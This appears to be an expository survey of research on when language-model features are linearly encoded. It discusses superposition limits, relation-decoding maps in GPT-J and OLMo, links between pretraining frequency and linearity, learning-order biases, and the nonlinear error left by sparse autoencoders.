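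At this point, truth is a magnitude code, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no weighted sum can separate true from false at the position of the first answer. Normalisation can make them linearly separable. Suppose the activation vector also has a component of 1 along some fixed direction, such as one that encodes position in the sequence. After a true statement, the whole vector has length 1, so dividing by the length leaves this component at 1. After a false statement, the length is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so the component shrinks to about 0.45. A threshold on this component between 0.45 and 1 then separates the two cases.

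Normalisation removes information encoded in a vector's length when the whole vector is scaled by the same factor. Here only part of the vector is scaled, so normalisation turns the difference in length into a difference along a fixed direction. The model benefits because the same rescaling makes it more confident about the second answer after a true first statement.

The researchers then let the model learn its own embeddings and attention, using training data in which 99 percent of the sequences were true. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, and only on the normalised activations. Small transformers trained on factual sentences in English showed the same two phases.

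The evidence that training on real text rewards this is weaker. In a set of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, so an accurate sentence such as "nobody was hurt" could count as false. In a more relevant test on Llama 3 8B, two false sentences before a factual prompt made the correct answer 4.55 times less likely than two true ones did, and steering the model from "false" towards "true" tended to raise that answer's probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect large models to use exactly the same mechanism, and consider theirs one of several possible mechanisms.

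### Room for many features

A network might need nonlinear codes if linear ones took up too many dimensions, as perhaps happens in very narrow recurrent networks. Superposition greatly reduces this need.

But a feature can have a direction without being easy to read. Garg and colleagues call features linearly represented if they combine additively, and linearly accessible if a weighted sum also recovers each coefficient to within an error ε. They point out that Elhage and colleagues treated the first property as implying the second. The argument that networks should learn linear encodings because they are easy to read depends on linear accessibility.

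Garg and colleagues show that if m features share d dimensions and any k of them can be active, accurate linear reading in the worst case requires d to grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) · log(m/k). The k² log m dimensions that random directions need are therefore close to this minimum.

The limit comes from the rank of the table that lists how strongly each readout responds to each feature's direction. Ideally, this table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But the vectors have only d dimensions, so the table's rank is at most d, and a low-rank table can't be that close to the ideal in every entry. If d is too small, some readout responds to many other features in the same way, and an input that activates k of them shifts the reading by more than ε. Adding a constant and a nonlinear activation function to the readout doesn't help much.

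These results require every reading to be accurate for every possible combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks only that readings be accurate with high probability for a typical combination. With random directions and no noise, it is enough to have

d ≥ (2k / ε²) · ln(2m / δ)

where δ is the chance that any of the m readings is off by more than ε. The number of dimensions now grows in proportion to k instead of k².

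Suppose there are a million features, 100 of them active, and we accept a 1 percent chance that any reading is off by more than 0.5. The formula gives about 15,000 dimensions. If random directions must work for every combination of active features, a similar calculation gives about 2.6 million, more than the million needed to give each feature its own perpendicular direction. Superposition is therefore useful for linear reading mainly because the worst combinations are rare. Even 15,000 dimensions is more than the Llama-2 models have. With 8,192, the formula allows about 53 active features, though it is a cautious estimate and a later layer doesn't need all million readings at once.

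In the typical case, the number of dimensions needed for linear reading thus grows at a similar rate to the k log(m/k) needed for a nonlinear decoder, so a network may gain little from a more complicated decoder. The constants could still matter, because the factor 2/ε² is 8 for an error of 0.5 and 200 for an error of 0.1.

Linear codes also tolerate noise well. Vompa compares them with a list of the active features' index numbers and coefficients, which takes only about 2k numbers for k active features. A small error in a linear code shifts each reading slightly, but a small error in an index number changes which feature it refers to. The list also changes abruptly as features switch on and off, which makes it hard to learn by gradient descent. This argument applies to codes with jumps, such as packed codes, but not to smooth curves.

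### The theorems cover the last layer

The theorems by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues start from the softmax formula, so they apply only to the activation vector immediately before the output layer. Lee and colleagues note that the clearest linear features often appear elsewhere. In studies of sentiment and of steering models away from toxic language, for instance, probes and steering worked best in the middle layers and became less effective towards the final layers.

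A direction in a middle layer of a transformer need not carry over to the last layer, even though each layer only adds to the residual stream. As John Hewitt explains in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, adding a vector at one layer changes the inputs of all later layers, which respond nonlinearly. Suppose one entry of the stream is 2 and a later layer adds ReLU(entry − 3) to it. The layer adds nothing, so the entry stays at 2. If we first steer the entry up by 2, to 4, the layer adds 1 and the entry ends at 5. Adding 2 therefore changes the final value by 3, while adding 1 would have changed it by only 1.

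Hewitt adds that the sum means little, because we can write the activations of any network as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one for the latest layer and zero for the rest. He thinks residual connections probably make it easier to learn functions that respond well to additive changes. But he regards the success of steering as an experimental finding that the architecture doesn't guarantee.

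Yang and colleagues offer a theory that does cover hidden layers, though for much simpler networks. They study networks without nonlinear functions that learn from data with two yes-or-no features, such as shape and colour, and they solve for the similarity α between the shape differences for red and blue objects. If L is the number of hidden layers and α_x and α_y are the similarities in the inputs and in the training targets, the last hidden layer ends training with

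arctanh α = (1/(L + 1)) · arctanh α_x + (L/(L + 1)) · arctanh α_y

The function arctanh stretches the range from −1 to 1 over the whole number line. On this stretched scale, the formula is a weighted average that gives the targets more weight in deeper networks. If the differences are perpendicular in the inputs (α_x = 0) and fairly well aligned in the targets (α_y = 0.6), α is 0.33 with one hidden layer, 0.48 with three and 0.54 with seven. If the differences are perfectly aligned in the targets, as with separate yes-or-no labels for shape and colour, α reaches 1.

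The theory explains why offsets in real networks are often only roughly constant. Alignment can also rise above its final value during training and then fall back. Small starting weights make the peak higher and can keep the alignment near 1 for so long that it looks permanent.

Nonlinear functions generally make the offsets less constant. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, passing activations through a ReLU or a smooth S-shaped function can't increase a positive α. They tested this in Gemma 4 by removing the nonlinear function from the layer just before the activations they measured. The alignment improved for all 18 bilingual word relations they tested, such as English to Spanish, and probes became about one percentage point more accurate on average.

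In this theory, alignment rises steadily from layer to layer whenever the targets are better aligned than the inputs. Small image networks and DINOv3 followed this pattern. But the theory doesn't explain why sentiment directions in some language models are clearest in the middle layers and fade later. A plausible explanation is that the last layers represent fewer general features because they specialize in predicting the exact next token, but this doesn't follow from any of these theories.

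### Linear tools find linear features

The apparent success of linear codes may also reflect the tools researchers use. Lee and colleagues' survey lists 38 papers that assume linear representations to justify methods such as probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, and only six that report counterexamples. A researcher whose linear probe scores poorly may well conclude that the model lacks the feature. A sparse autoencoder describes whatever it finds as a sum of directions.

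Vompa points out that standard sparse autoencoders could miss features that a transformer can decode. The autoencoder's encoder reads each feature with one weighted sum and a simple nonlinear function, so it has much the same limits as a linear probe. A transformer can in principle decode in several steps, estimating the active features, subtracting them and correcting the estimate. A model that did this could store features too densely for an autoencoder to recover, and researchers would see only the features that were easier to read.

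This makes the number of published linear features poor evidence about what share of all features are linear. It matters less for results where a nonlinear code had a fair chance of being detected, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison of linear and nonlinear probes for places and dates. Linear tools have also revealed nonlinear shapes, such as the calendar circles that Engels and colleagues found with a sparse autoencoder.

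Even a comparison with nonlinear probes can miss a code if the probes are the wrong kind. Ordinary nonlinear probes, for example, missed the magnitude code in small recurrent networks.

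## When a feature becomes linear: data frequency, learning order and model size

The theories of linear encoding mostly cover simplified networks or a model's last layer, so they don't determine which features of a large model are linear. Measured linearity varies widely, even among facts that the model can output correctly.

### One linear map for a whole relation

The fact that Miles Davis plays the trumpet links a subject (Miles Davis) to an answer (trumpet) through a relation (plays the instrument). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested 47 relations in GPT-J to see whether a single linear map per relation could take the model from any subject to its answer. The map starts from s, the activation vector at the last token of the subject's name in some earlier layer. It estimates o, the final vector from which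 the model predicts the answer:

o ≈ βWs + b

W measures how much a small change in each entry of s changes each entry of o, averaged over eight example subjects, and b is a constant vector. W alone underestimates the change in o, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply it by β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J.

If we replace o with the map's output and ignore the final normalisation, the score of a token with output vector u is (βWᵀu)·s + u·b, a weighted sum of the entries of s plus a constant. So a relation with a good map has a linear readout for every possible answer, and all these readouts come from the same W.

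Hernandez and colleagues scored the maps on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the map and the model predict the same first token for new subjects. Causality is how often a change to s, computed by running the map backwards, makes the model switch to another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.

Almost half of the relations exceeded 60 percent faithfulness. For country capitals, faithfulness was 84 to 87 percent, depending on the wording of the prompt, and causality was 92 to 94 percent. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6 percent faithfulness, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

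Across all relations, causality averaged 81 percent and faithfulness 59 percent. The comparison is biased toward causality because Hernandez and colleagues chose, for each relation, the layer where the edits worked best.

A map estimated from eight countries can predict the capital of a ninth only if the ninth country's vector already encodes its capital in the same way as the others. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this is harder when the answers are names of people or companies, because there are so many of them, and that the model may then retrieve the answer over several layers. But they did not identify another code for chief executives. Lee and colleagues' survey lists such relations under "representation not found", separately from circles and other known nonlinear codes. That category seems right, because knowing that several linear methods failed across GPT-J's layers doesn't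 tell us what the model does instead.

### How often subject and answer occur together

Capitals also appear next to their countries in text far more often than most chief executives appear next to their companies. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether this explains the difference. They studied about 25 factual relations from the same collection in GPT-J and the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo. OLMo's developers publish its training data in order, so the researchers could count how often each subject and answer had occurred in the same training sequence by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

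The main score was causality, because an early checkpoint that gives the same answer to every input can still score high on faithfulness. Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occurred together, and less strongly with the frequency of either one alone.

Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear when its causality is above 0.9. Relations consistently reached this level once their subjects and answers had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This was true no matter when in training they reached that count, and a common enough relation was already linear at the first checkpoint. Some rarer relations were linear too, so a linear map is very likely above these thresholds but still possible below them.

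Accuracy and linearity usually rose together, but not always. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time when given five examples, but the causality of that relation was only 44 percent. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. For foods and their countries of origin, causality reached 65 percent during training while accuracy was still 42 percent.

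The relationship between frequency and linearity is strong enough that linearity can help estimate frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate how often an answer appears in the training data from the linearity of its relation and the probability the model assigns to the answer. For relations not used to train the regression, about 70 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. That share was about 30 percentage points lower when the regression used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. But the regression could barely predict how often subject and answer occurred together, the count most closely tied to linearity.

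These results don't show that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would require training models on altered data, which Merullo and colleagues rule out as too expensive. Common relations also tend to differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, relations about countries involve a small set of well-known names, while relations about people's mothers involve many obscure ones. Still, the finding fits the theoretical prediction that training favours features that are both common and useful.

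Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a weaker link. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness ranged from 87.5 percent for capitals to 7.5 percent for people's fathers. Faithfulness had a correlation of only 0.46 with how often subject and answer occurred together, compared with 0.57 for the frequency of the answer alone. The two studies used different models, relations, scores and kinds of correlation, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the later result makes it less certain that co-occurrence is the main factor.

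Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor. They put each subject into the prompt "{} is known for" and used a linear approximation of the model to estimate which words the model associates with the subject. They then scored how high the model's answer to the real question, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, ranked among these words. The ranking uses no information about the relation, yet the score had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In one of these, Qwen3 8B, simply decoding the subject's vector as if it were the final one gave a higher correlation, 0.79.

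They conclude that linearity depends mostly on how readily the subject evokes the answer, and much less on the relation. An experiment with 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city supports this. The linear map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 correct capitals when the researchers kept its constant b but replaced βWs with the corresponding term from the map for largest cities. The constant alone gave none. The constant thus seems to select the relation, while the other term supplies what the model associates with the country.

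The number of possible answers explains many of the exceptions. The map for the gender of a name does better than predicted because there are only two possible answers, while the maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives, which have many, do worse. Scoring only the first token also inflates some results. When asked where people studied, the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, and the map is scored as correct for producing the same word.

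### Linear facts are easier to build on

If a weighted sum already separates European places from Asian ones, a model should easily learn a new fact about all European places. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by assigning each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They fine-tuned models on sentences that linked places to animals without mentioning continents, then asked the models about places left out of the fine-tuning. A model that has learned to link Paris with the crab should also link Munich with it.

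They did this with 70 relations in eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how linear each original relation was. They reduced the subjects' activation vectors to the 16 directions of greatest variation, trained a linear probe to predict the answers from them, and tested it on other subjects. Each relation's score was the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

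Every model learned its fine-tuning examples perfectly, but generalised better for some relations than for others. Within each model, generalisation correlated closely with how linear the original relation was. The table gives the range of correlations across the eleven models, first without and then with controls for other possible causes.

| Held constant | Correlation between linearity and generalisation |
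|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| How accurately the model recalls the original facts | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Number of possible answers | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Number of subjects in fine-tuning | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| How often the subjects occur in a large text collection | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| All four | 0.70 to 0.82 |

Recall was a weaker predictor. Its correlation was 0.63 to 0.74, and this fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 when linearity was held constant. A model can therefore recall a set of facts well and still generalise poorly from them.

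The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. A model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect put Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated the wrong animals back in this way and divided the credit for each error among several possible explanations. The linear probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 8.8 percent when the errors were shuffled among subjects. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

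This is some of the best evidence that linear readability matters for what a model can learn, and not only for what researchers can find. It fits the argument that a feature with a consistent direction helps a network generalise. It is still a correlation, because Mehri and Schütze did not make any relation more or less linear. Their probe also uses only the 16 directions of greatest variation, so a relation can be linearly readable and still score low if its answers account for little of the variation between subjects.

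### Simple features take up more room

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows that a network can represent some features much more prominently than others it computes equally well. In the paper's simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to report two features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1.

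The trained networks always reported both features correctly. The last layer computes each report as a weighted sum of the activations before it, so both features could be read linearly from those activations. But the easy feature explained far more of the activations' variance. In a plot of the two directions of greatest variation, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. A researcher with only this plot could easily conclude that the network had not learned the hard feature.

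The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance that feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first to separate the effect of difficulty from that of learning order. This narrowed the gap in explained variance between the two features, but the gap disappeared only when they also counted the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. Networks seem to spread a hard feature over several intermediate patterns, only some of which correspond to the feature itself.

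Features that were present in 10 percent of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features that were present in 50 percent. Part of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that adds a fixed vector v in a share p of the examples, and nothing in the rest, contributes p(1 − p) times the squared length of v to the variance. Even if both vectors have the same length, the common feature contributes 0.25 times the squared length and the rare one only 0.09 times.

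Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and image networks, with some exceptions and reversals. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier tended to explain more variance.

These biases affect which features researchers notice. Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders are both designed to account for as much variation as possible, so they are more likely to find simple and common features. If rare features are linear but too faint for the usual methods to recover, that could explain some of the apparent link between frequency and linearity.

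### Structure that appears early and fades

Offsets can also be constant for part of training and then start to vary. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input describes a colour and a shape, and the model must predict one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE or BLUE_STAR. Nothing in the training loss relates the eight labels to one another. A known result called neural collapse predicts that long training on such data makes the last-layer vectors for different labels equally distant from one another, so that a red circle is no closer to a red square than to a blue star.

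The models ended up near this arrangement, but they went through a different one first. After 30 passes through the data, the similarity between two inputs closely followed the number of attributes they shared. By 10,000 passes, most of this structure had faded.

Colour has a linear readout in both arrangements but a constant offset in only one. If similarity equals the number of shared attributes, the vector for a red circle is a red vector plus a circle vector, and changing red to blue shifts every shape by the same vector. Once the labels are equally far apart, the shift from red circle to blue circle is perpendicular to the shift from red square to blue square, so the offset is no longer constant. A weighted sum can still read out colour by adding the directions of the four red labels and subtracting those of the four blue ones, so a researcher who used only a linear probe would miss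 the change.

The pattern matches the rise and later fall in alignment that Yang and colleagues derived for networks without nonlinear functions. Zhao and colleagues also found that the shared structure can remain visible in earlier layers after it fades from the last one. This might help explain why some directions in language models are clearest in the middle layers.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models, which are usually trained on most of their text about once rather than thousands of times. Their training may end while the shared structure is still strong. In OLMo-7B, relations above the frequency threshold had high causality at every checkpoint Merullo and colleagues tested, with no sign of a general collapse. But causality doesn't measure whether offsets are constant, so it might not detect this kind of change.

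### Are larger models more linear?

Larger networks have more dimensions, so they should have less need for compressed nonlinear codes, such as the magnitude code in narrow recurrent networks. But there is little evidence that larger language models encode features more linearly.

The most direct comparison is between the two OLMo models. The smaller one needed about four times as many co-occurrences as the larger one for a nearly perfect linear map. But GPT-J is almost as large as OLMo-7B and needed twice as many, so size can't be the only factor. Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions from three models. Accuracy and causality also mostly rise together, so the larger OLMo model may simply have learned the facts from fewer examples.

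The same problem affects the probes for places and dates, which fit better in larger models. A larger model encodes the locations of more places, which would improve the fit of any probe, linear or nonlinear. To show that the encoding is also more linear, linear probes would have to recover a larger share of the encoded information. In the Llama-2 models, nonlinear probes were hardly any better than linear ones at any size, so that share can't have grown much with size.

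Hernandez and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA-13B. Relations that were more linear in GPT-J tended to be more linear in these models too, with rank correlations of 0.85 for GPT-2-XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B, so the differences between relations persist across a roughly ninefold range of sizes. Mehri and Schütze's correlations were about as high for the 27-billion-parameter model as for those with 2 or 3 billion. This shows that linearity is similarly useful at those sizes, but not that it increases with size.

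With their artificial languages, Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally developed clearer shared structure early in training and then lost more of it, so whether a larger model looked more linear depended on when they measured it. These studies show that linear methods often recover more from larger models, but not that a larger share of what those models encode is linear.

### What a linear dictionary leaves out

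Studies of chosen features can't show how much of an activation vector is linear overall. Sparse autoencoders offer a more general test because they try to rebuild the whole vector from a few directions in a learned dictionary, though they never rebuild it completely. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the remaining error, the "dark matter" of the title, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

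They first asked how much of the error a linear function of the original activation vector can predict. The toy network shows why a linear feature missing from the dictionary leaves an error that such a function can predict. Suppose the dictionary contains the direction for war but not the one for the year. It reconstructs the vector (9, 5) as the baseline plus war's contribution, (1, 2) + 3·(1, 1) = (4, 5), which leaves an error of (5, 0). The probe for the year (first number minus second plus one) returns 5, so multiplying its result by (1, 0) predicts the error exactly.

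In the real models, a linear function typically predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15 to 72 percent. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, widening the dictionary reduced the linear part, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features also stayed roughly constant. If this trend continues, even a very wide dictionary will leave some of the activation unexplained. In some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank a little.

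Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left about 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Restoring either part to the rebuilt activations improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't just noise that the model ignores.

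The nonlinear error may not consist of nonlinear features, because an autoencoder can produce such errors even when every feature is linear. Its encoder switches features off below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, a feature with an intensity of 0.2 is missing from the reconstruction and leaves an error of 0.2 times its direction, while a feature with an intensity of 0.3 may leave no error. In that case, the error rises with intensity up to the threshold and then drops to zero, which no linear function can match.

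Engels and colleagues partly tested this explanation by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of directions. The total error fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a poor encoder is probably not its main cause. But the search was still limited to the same small number of features, and any method with that limit has to leave weak features out.

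Another of their results favours linear encodings. If features have nearly perpendicular directions and each has a fixed intensity when active, every active feature adds a fixed amount to the squared length of the activation vector, so a linear function should be able to predict that squared length. For the full activation vectors, it did so almost perfectly. It predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error less well. Engels and colleagues infer that this error probably isn't a sparse sum of linear features that the dictionary has yet to learn, but they leave open what it is.

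Nonlinear codes would not necessarily end up in the nonlinear error either. If a dictionary missed the circle for the days of the week entirely, the error would contain the activation vector's component in the plane of the circle. A linear function can compute that component, although no single direction gives the day's angle. A packed code that the dictionary missed would also leave a linearly predictable error, because its two numbers share a single coefficient along one direction.
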